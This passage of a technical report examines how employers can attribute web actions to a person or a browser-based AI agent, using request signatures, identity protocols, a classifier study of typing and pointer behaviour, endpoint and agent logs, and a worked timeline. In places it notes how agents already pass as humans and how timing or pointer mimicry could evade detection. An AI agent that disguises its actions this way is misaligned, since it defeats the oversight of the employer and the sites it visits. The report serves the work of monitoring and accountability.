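| On the provider's servers | Yes or no | Never receives them | Never receives them |
| On the clerk's laptop | No | Nothing to read | Nothing to read |
| On the clerk's laptop | Yes | Signature hidden in the tunnel | Can read and check the signature |

Only the last case would help the company. If an agent in the clerk's Chrome signed only the requests that resulted from its own clicks, the decrypted log could distinguish the agent's requests from the clerk's, even when the two took turns. But the browser would have to track which click led to which request.

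The provider would also have to protect its private key. If the key were on the laptop, the clerk or a malicious program might copy it and sign other traffic. The provider could keep the key on its own server and sign requests there, but every request would then have to wait for that server.

A missing signature is very weak evidence that a person ran the session. Suppose agents run 50 of 1,000 sessions on the company's laptops and sign five of them. TLS inspection would identify those five, but 45 of the remaining 995 would still be agent sessions. The chance that an unsigned session came from an agent would therefore be about 4.5%, compared with 5% for all sessions.

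### Who signs today

Few agents sign their requests, and most of those known to do so run in the cloud. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six explicitly combined a User-Agent like Chrome's with a home or local network address, which makes their traffic resemble a person's. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

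Cloudflare's list was longer even in August 2025. In *The age of agents*, Lee introduced a "signed agent" category with four members: ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Browserbase and Anchor Browser provide remote browsers for other companies' agents, so a survey of finished agents could reasonably leave them out. Goose may be an exception to the cloud pattern, because its makers designed it to run locally. However, Lee describes all four as having remote browsers, so Goose's listing does not establish that it signs requests from a user's laptop.

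OpenAI's Dots shows the difficulty for employers most clearly. According to Maynard, this agent signs its requests when it works in OpenAI's cloud but not when it uses the customer's own computer. OpenAI advises customers to try their own connected computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. If the toner shop blocks the cloud browser and the clerk follows that advice, the agent's requests to the shop pass through the company's proxy for the first time but no longer carry a signature.

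The standard is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published the first working-group version on September 1, 2026, according to the document history in its *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Cloudflare's directory of bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, but the total does not measure how many agents sign their requests, because the directory also includes crawlers and bots that identify themselves in other ways.

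Web Bot Auth could spread quickly because websites can reward agents that sign their requests. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, presents the signature as a replacement for taking the sender's word. A shop that blocks unsigned automation gives providers a reason to adopt it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) likewise foresees a web that gives identified agents more access than anonymous ones. It also calls a browser agent's actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's. But a local agent that already passes for its user gains little by signing, and it may lose access to sites that block all agents.

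### Newer identity protocols

Newer proposals are meant to show what a user has authorized, which Web Bot Auth does not. Meta and Sierra, which makes AI for customer service, presented the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, in October 2026. With Poppy, an agent identifies itself to a business, and the customer decides whether the agent may view an account, make changes or both. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* describes a demonstration in which Muse connected to the agent of the mortgage company Rocket and obtained a preapproval letter within moments. OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have joined as design partners.

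Poppy could give Rocket a clear record of an agent's permissions, but the customer's employer would not receive it. A connection between Meta's cloud and Rocket would never cross the employer's network. If a local agent used Poppy, TLS would hide the exchange unless the employer decrypted it.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes AI agents as intermediaries that prevent websites from recognizing their users. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026) retells its example of an assistant named Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords, a bank can ban only Ezra, which also locks out the other three. Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity propose Trusted Agent Delegation, which would combine several levels of user identification with reputation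 records. They are still forming a working group.

This could eventually help a shop identify the customer behind a disputed purchase. An employer investigating a cloud agent would also want to know which employee set the task, but could find out only if the shop or the provider cooperated.

Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, are a proposed way to tell whether a person is involved at all. Cloudflare announced it in June 2026 with Shopify and the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge. A website with good reason to believe a visitor is human would issue an anonymous token, which the visitor's browser could present to other sites. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026) reports that the partners had not yet released anything for sites to test.

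Even a working token might not distinguish the clerk's two toner purchases, because a person is involved in both. The clerk either clicks through the shop or assigns the job to the agent. The partners also intend the tokens to be anonymous and impossible to link, so an employer should not expect to trace one to a particular employee.

### Figures from company devices

Cequence, Akamai and Cloudflare observed agents at websites or on the servers in front of them, so their observations don't show whether a company can separate people from agents at the edge of its own network. Akamai has also published figures on company devices, which are closer to an employer's situation. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* reports that 40% of enterprise users had installed AI browser extensions and that 47% of AI conversations on company devices went through personal accounts.

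Akamai sells tools for monitoring such use, and its figures count extensions and conversations, not clicks by agents. The figures still suggest that AI services are common in offices, so a connection to one is a poor sign that an agent is browsing. Employers also can't normally request activity records from a provider for employees' personal accounts, only for the accounts they manage.

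## What browsers, endpoints and account logs record that the network does not

The clerk and a local agent ordering the same toner in the same copy of Chrome differ most in how they type, scroll and click, and Chrome does not send a record of those movements to the proxy. Wang and colleagues measured them in May 2026 with FP-Agent, a classifier they trained on visits to their own test site. An employer can keep other records on its endpoints (the laptops and other devices staff use) and in its accounts, and can use a few of these to identify who or what initiated a single click.

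### Seven agents and 56 students

The test site gave each visitor a separate address containing ten random characters and returned an error for any other address, which kept stray crawlers out of the data. Visitors booked a flight, put three keyboards in a shopping cart and posted a summary of a forum discussion. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each: Claude for Chrome, Comet, Atlas, Browser Use, Skyvern and two cloud agents, ChatGPT Agent and Manus. The 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. (That would make 504 human visits, but the paper gives 546.)

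FP-Agent used 418 features of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, and 50 features of behavior from page events. The researchers trained it on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. The F1 scores were:

| Evidence | Agents only | Agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser characteristics | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Page events | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With browser characteristics alone, FP-Agent mostly confused one agent with another. Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had identical characteristics on a Mac, so it labeled all three as Atlas. The students were easier to tell from the agents because they used their own computers, and Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may well share characteristics elsewhere. The students' version of the site also had some identifying scripts switched off to protect their privacy, and the missing values may have helped FP-Agent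 recognize their visits as human. The clerk and a local agent share the same browser on the same laptop, so even 0.822 is too optimistic for an office.

### Typing, pointer movement and scrolling

For each key press, the script recorded how long the visitor held the key and how much time passed before the next one. The averages, in milliseconds, were:

| Visitor | Gap between keys | Time held | How the visitor enters text |
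|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 120.4 | 97.5 | Types |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 10.2 | Types |
| Manus | 1.4 | 52.9 | Types |
| Skyvern | 9.5 | 11.3 | Inserts long text directly, then types the last 20 characters |
| Claude | 0.6 | 0.9 | Fills the field directly, but types if told to |
| ChatGPT Agent | None | 66.6 | Pastes with Ctrl+V |
| Comet | None | 3.0 | Pastes, after pressing Ctrl+A on Windows |
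| Atlas | None | None | Pastes without pressing keys |

At these speeds, a student would need about 22 seconds to type a 100-character message, and Claude would need 0.15 seconds. The gaps between students' keystrokes also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for every agent that typed. Students also often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one.

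A company could not take its thresholds from an agent's source code. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and a hold of 1 millisecond, but the page registered a gap of about 5 milliseconds and a hold of about 10. Wang and colleagues suspect that the browser queues the events and processes them in bursts. If so, the timings could vary with the laptop's speed.

Pointer movement separated people from agents even more clearly. A student's mouse produced a stream of events along a curved path, while an agent's click produced a single movement event at the target, immediately followed by the press and release. Agents scrolled in jumps, either straight to the element they needed or in several short steps. People usually scrolled more smoothly and for longer, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled longer and farther on average than the students, so a rule that treats long scrolls as human would misclassify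 it.

Pauses can also help identify an agent. Akamai's *Identifying Agentic Automation* reports gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events in agent sessions and attributes them to the model choosing its next step. Its classifier misclassified some people who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Office work includes many such visits, such as when a clerk follows a link in an email to download one invoice.

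These measurements contradict a claim about Atlas. Cirlig and Abu Daula (2025), in *ChatGPT Atlas vs Perplexity Comet*, wrote that websites got the same experience from Atlas whether a person or the agent was in control, because the part of Atlas that loaded pages did not distinguish their commands. The claim may hold for browser characteristics, which do not depend on who is clicking. But Atlas's agent pasted its text and jumped to its targets, and a page can register both. (Their employer, HUMAN, sells agent detection.)

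### Limits of the near-perfect score

FP-Agent did much worse on a task it had not met in training. The researchers trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, with these F1 scores:

| Task kept out of training | Page events | Page events and browser characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.800 | 0.932 |
| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |
| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |

Adding browser characteristics kept the score above 0.93, but the scores for page events alone are more relevant to an agent running in the clerk's own Chrome. Those scores also fall when one agent is mistaken for another, so FP-Agent may have separated people from agents better than 0.630 suggests.

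The human sample was also small and narrow. Only about 109 of the test visits would have been human. Even if FP-Agent had recognized all of them, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 2.7%, far above the 0.2% that a company with few agents would need. The real uncertainty is larger because each student made several visits, and visits by the same student could appear in both training and testing. Kang and colleagues' perfect page-event score was based on even fewer people.

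University students are also a poor sample of office staff, some of whom dictate text or control the pointer by voice. A password manager fills in a login form without key presses, much as an agent does. FP-Agent needed about three minutes of page events to reach its best score, so it would be less reliable on a short visit.

Agents may also start to act more like people. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the seven agents tried to avoid detection. A developer could add uneven pauses to Browser Use with a small code change. Imitating pointer paths would take more work but is possible.

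### What Cloudflare blocked

The researchers also turned on two free Cloudflare controls, one that blocks chosen AI crawlers and assistants and one that blocks AI bots in general. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare probably recognized Manus because it identifies itself, since Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots.

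Cloudflare blocked some requests connected with Claude and Comet, but those requests came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, and the agents in the local browsers kept working. A local agent's task can therefore cause two sets of visits to a website, one from the laptop and one from the vendor's servers. The employer's proxy would record only the visits from the laptop.

The comparison favors FP-Agent because it was trained on these seven agents doing these tasks on this site, and Cloudflare was not. The comparison also did not include Cloudflare's paid bot detection. The result still shows that site owners cannot rely on Cloudflare's free controls to stop undeclared agents.

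### Records that a company can keep itself

An employer could collect page events beyond its own websites by installing a browser extension on every laptop. FP-Agent's measures do not need the text people type, so the extension could store the times of keystrokes without the characters. But typing rhythm can identify individuals, and staff may reasonably regard such an extension as a keystroke logger. Most companies will start with records their existing products can provide.

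| Record | What it can prove about the initiator | What it misses | Cost to staff privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed-browser log | Whose browser profile was in use | Cloud agents, unmanaged browsers | Page addresses and file names, sometimes personal account names |
| Extension inventory | An agent was available | Agents built into a browser or desktop app, cloud agents | Low |
| Process record | Which program made a connection | The difference between clerk and agent in one browser, cloud agents | Moderate, as it lists the programs people run |
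| Input and automation record | Whether a click came from the mouse or from software | Cloud agents | High, close to keystroke logging |
| Agent's action log | Which steps the model chose, and whose account set the task | Personal accounts, agents without such a log | High, as it holds prompts and page text |
| Identity-provider grants | An application had permission to use an account | Agents that use an existing browser session | Low to moderate |
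| Application audit log | Which account performed an action | The difference between clerk and local agent | Moderate, as it covers each person's work |

### Managed browsers and extensions

A company that manages its staff's Chrome browsers can have them report certain events to an administrator. As of May 2026, Google's *Chrome log events* lists fields for the page address, the Chrome profile, the device and the operating-system user. The "trigger type" field gives the user action behind an event, such as a file upload. None of the listed fields distinguishes a user from an agent, so the clerk's upload and the agent's would probably look the same. The log can also include the account an employee is signed in to a web application with, even if it is a personal Google account.

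Chrome itself records some of the difference. According to Berschadski, a product manager at Google, Chrome History marks pages that the agent visited in the background as agent actions, and the agent keeps a work log in the browser tab. He describes both as tools for the employee. They would also help an investigator with access to the laptop, though a mark on a page visit does not show whether the employee or the agent made each click on that page. He wrote in August, so Google may since have added a similar mark to the administrators' log.

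Restrictions on an agent can also be evidence. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) describes a feature, then in limited preview, that lets Copilot browse by itself on sites that administrators choose. If the toner shop is not one of those sites, that feature probably did not place the order, but another agent could have.

An inventory of the extensions on each laptop can show that the clerk had Claude's extension installed at eleven o'clock, but not that Claude clicked anything. It would miss Chrome's auto browse, which is built into the browser. Cirlig and Abu Daula found that Comet's agent works through an internal extension that does not appear on Comet's extensions page. According to Anthropic, the Claude desktop app is also getting its own browser, which needs no extension.

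Claude's extension also leaves evidence in the proxy log. Its chat traffic goes to the same hosts as that of Claude's other products, but the extension also connects to bridge.claudeusercontent.com, which the Claude desktop app uses too. A log entry for that host does not show that a program acted, but it is better evidence of a program that can act than an entry for claude.ai, which anyone chatting on the website produces.

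Companies that buy Google's security-monitoring service can get more detail, including which hosts an extension contacted and when it opened, changed or closed a tab. An extension that opened the shop's page would be worth investigating, although ordinary tab managers open pages too. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) announced a preview of further reports on extensions that read data from web pages or insert code into them. Google designed these reports to catch malicious extensions. A report that an extension read a page would not show that it clicked anything there, because it may have read the page only to summarize it.

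### Programs and clicks on the laptop

Akamai claims that security tools cannot tell a user's click from an agent's. Whether this is true on the laptop depends on what the tools there record.

Some tools record which program opened each network connection. Schiffer, a security architect at Akamai, recommends such records for monitoring agents. They would distinguish the clerk's Chrome from Comet, the ChatGPT desktop app and a Python program that calls a language model, but they cannot distinguish the clerk from an agent in the clerk's Chrome, so Akamai's claim is correct for this kind of record.

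Many endpoint tools also store the command that started a program. A framework such as Playwright starts its browser with settings that open an automation channel, and these settings can appear in the command. They would show that the browser behind svc-purchasing is automated, but a fixed test script would leave the same trace. An agent that works through an extension in the clerk's everyday Chrome does not need to start a new browser, so it may leave no such command.

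A tool that recorded both the operating system's input and the clicks inside Chrome could tell most of the agent's clicks from the clerk's. A person's click travels from the mouse through the operating system to Chrome. An agent that uses Chrome's debugger interface creates the click inside Chrome, so the operating system registers no mouse input. Some agents instead move the system's pointer, but Windows marks software-generated mouse and keyboard input.

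There appears to be no published test of an endpoint product that does this. Akamai's claim may describe the products now on sale, but not a limit on what a laptop can record. Such a tool would make mistakes, because dictation and remote-support programs generate input on people's behalf. It could show that software had clicked, but not that a language model had chosen the click.

### The agent's own log

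An agent's provider can record the model's actions directly. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes such a log for companies on its Enterprise plan. Once a company enables it, Anthropic stores each session's prompts, Claude's replies, its tool calls (commands such as a click) and their results. The log covers the chat built into Claude's Chrome extension, among other products. The company gets much of what it would otherwise have to decrypt and decode at its proxy, without installing anything on the laptop.

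Anthropic states that a transcript shows what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". A command to click is therefore strong evidence of what the model chose, but the click may have failed or the user may have stopped it. The result that follows usually shows whether the click went through, because it includes an error flag and often text from the next page. Transcripts leave out images, so if an agent works from screenshots, the log may record where it clicked but not the picture needed to tell which button was there.

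Anthropic records sessions in this log only while the employee is signed in with the company's Enterprise account, so conversations through personal accounts are missing. A company can reduce this gap with a Chrome policy that limits Claude's extension to its own organization. If the company has turned on the settings for handling American health data, the log omits all sessions from the Chrome extension.

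A second log covers Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, when it runs in the Claude desktop app. The app sends events to the employer as they happen. All events caused by one prompt share an identifier, which lets an investigator trace an action back to the employee's instruction. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the events also show whether the employee approved or rejected an action, or whether it ran automatically under existing permissions. Approval shows that the employee authorized the action, though the model still chose it.

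By default, current versions of the desktop app leave out prompts, replies and the details of commands, so an investigator could see that a tool ran at 11:01 but not which page it opened. The company can add those details, but doing so reduces privacy. The transcripts also put privacy at risk, because Anthropic does not mask passwords, addresses or personal data in them and keeps them for six years by default. An employee who asks Claude to summarize a medical letter may leave its text in the employer's records.

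Some logs with "agent" in their names record how agents are managed rather than what they do. One such Microsoft audit log records when administrators publish, update or remove Copilot agents, so it can show who made an agent available but not which websites the agent visited.

### Identity and application logs

Many agents get access to email or calendars through OAuth, which lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins, can record who approved which application and what the application is allowed to do. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, head of Resemble AI, advises companies to start their search for unapproved agents with these records. He suggests looking for applications that have full access to a mailbox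 and that only one employee has approved.

A grant shows that an application had access, but not whether it used that access. Grant records also miss an agent that works in a browser where the clerk is already signed in, because the agent uses the clerk's session and needs no grant. Login records are more useful for cloud agents, because the identity provider can record an unfamiliar address and browser when an agent signs in to the company's mail from the agent vendor's servers.

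A web application's audit log records what an account did, such as sharing a file or sending a message. It can fill the largest gap in the proxy log, but it is weak evidence of who acted. The sample record in Anthropic's *Compliance API* labels the person behind a new chat a "user_actor" and gives an email address, an IP address and a browser name. These fields could all be the same if a local agent had started the chat in the clerk's browser.

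Speed can help distinguish agents from people. Ahmed observes that agents using staff credentials look like very busy employees, and that nobody reads 400 emails in two minutes at three in the morning. However, a mail program could download that many messages just as quickly, and an agent that places one toner order would not stand out.

### One purchase in three records

The agent's toner purchase at eleven o'clock shows how these records fit together. Suppose the clerk uses an agent extension with a company account, and the agent leaves the final click to the clerk. Suppose also that the laptop has a tool that records input as described above. The proxy does not decrypt traffic, and an analyst has calculated when each tunnel opened. With invented values, the joined timeline could be:

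| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:59:58.3 | Proxy | mkeller's laptop opens a tunnel to assistant.example |
| 10:59:59 | Agent log | Prompt from mkeller's account: "Order one TN-24 for the Leeds office" |
| 11:00:00.3 | Proxy | The laptop opens a tunnel to shop.example.com |
| 11:01:12 | Agent log | Command: click "Add to basket" |
| 11:01:16.0 | Device | Click in the shop's tab through the debugger interface, with no mouse or keyboard input since 10:59:58 |
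| 11:01:17 | Agent log | Result: no error, then the text of the basket page |
| 11:02:44.5 | Proxy | The laptop opens a tunnel to pay.example.org |
| 11:03:05 | Agent log | Message to the user: "Please check the order and press Buy" |
| 11:03:31.7 | Device | Click with the physical mouse in the same tab |

To build this table, the analyst has to match the proxy's user name to the agent account and the laptop's address to the device record, and all the clocks must be synchronized. Anthropic's transcripts do not identify the laptop, so if the clerk were signed in on two machines, the analyst would need the proxy log to determine which one was in use.

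The times in an agent log can also be coarse. In Anthropic's sample transcript, Claude's command has the same timestamp, to the second, as the prompt it answers, and the result appears with the next call to the model. The command in the table is therefore timestamped 11:01:12, although the click came almost four seconds later. The agent log shows only that the click happened between 11:01:12 and 11:01:17, while the device record gives the exact time.

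The model's command at 11:01:12 shows that the agent chose to put the toner in the basket. The proxy lines are consistent with either the clerk or the agent doing it. The device record rules out the clerk's mouse, but not a fixed script or another extension clicking through the debugger. The command specifies which button to click, and the result confirms that the click worked.

The clerk clicked the purchase button. The agent had asked the clerk to press it, the agent's log contains no command to press it, and the device recorded the physical mouse. The prompt at 10:59:59 shows who set the task, provided nobody else was using mkeller's account. If the clerk had used a personal account with the agent, the company would have no agent log, and the entry at 11:01:16 would prove only that some software had clicked.
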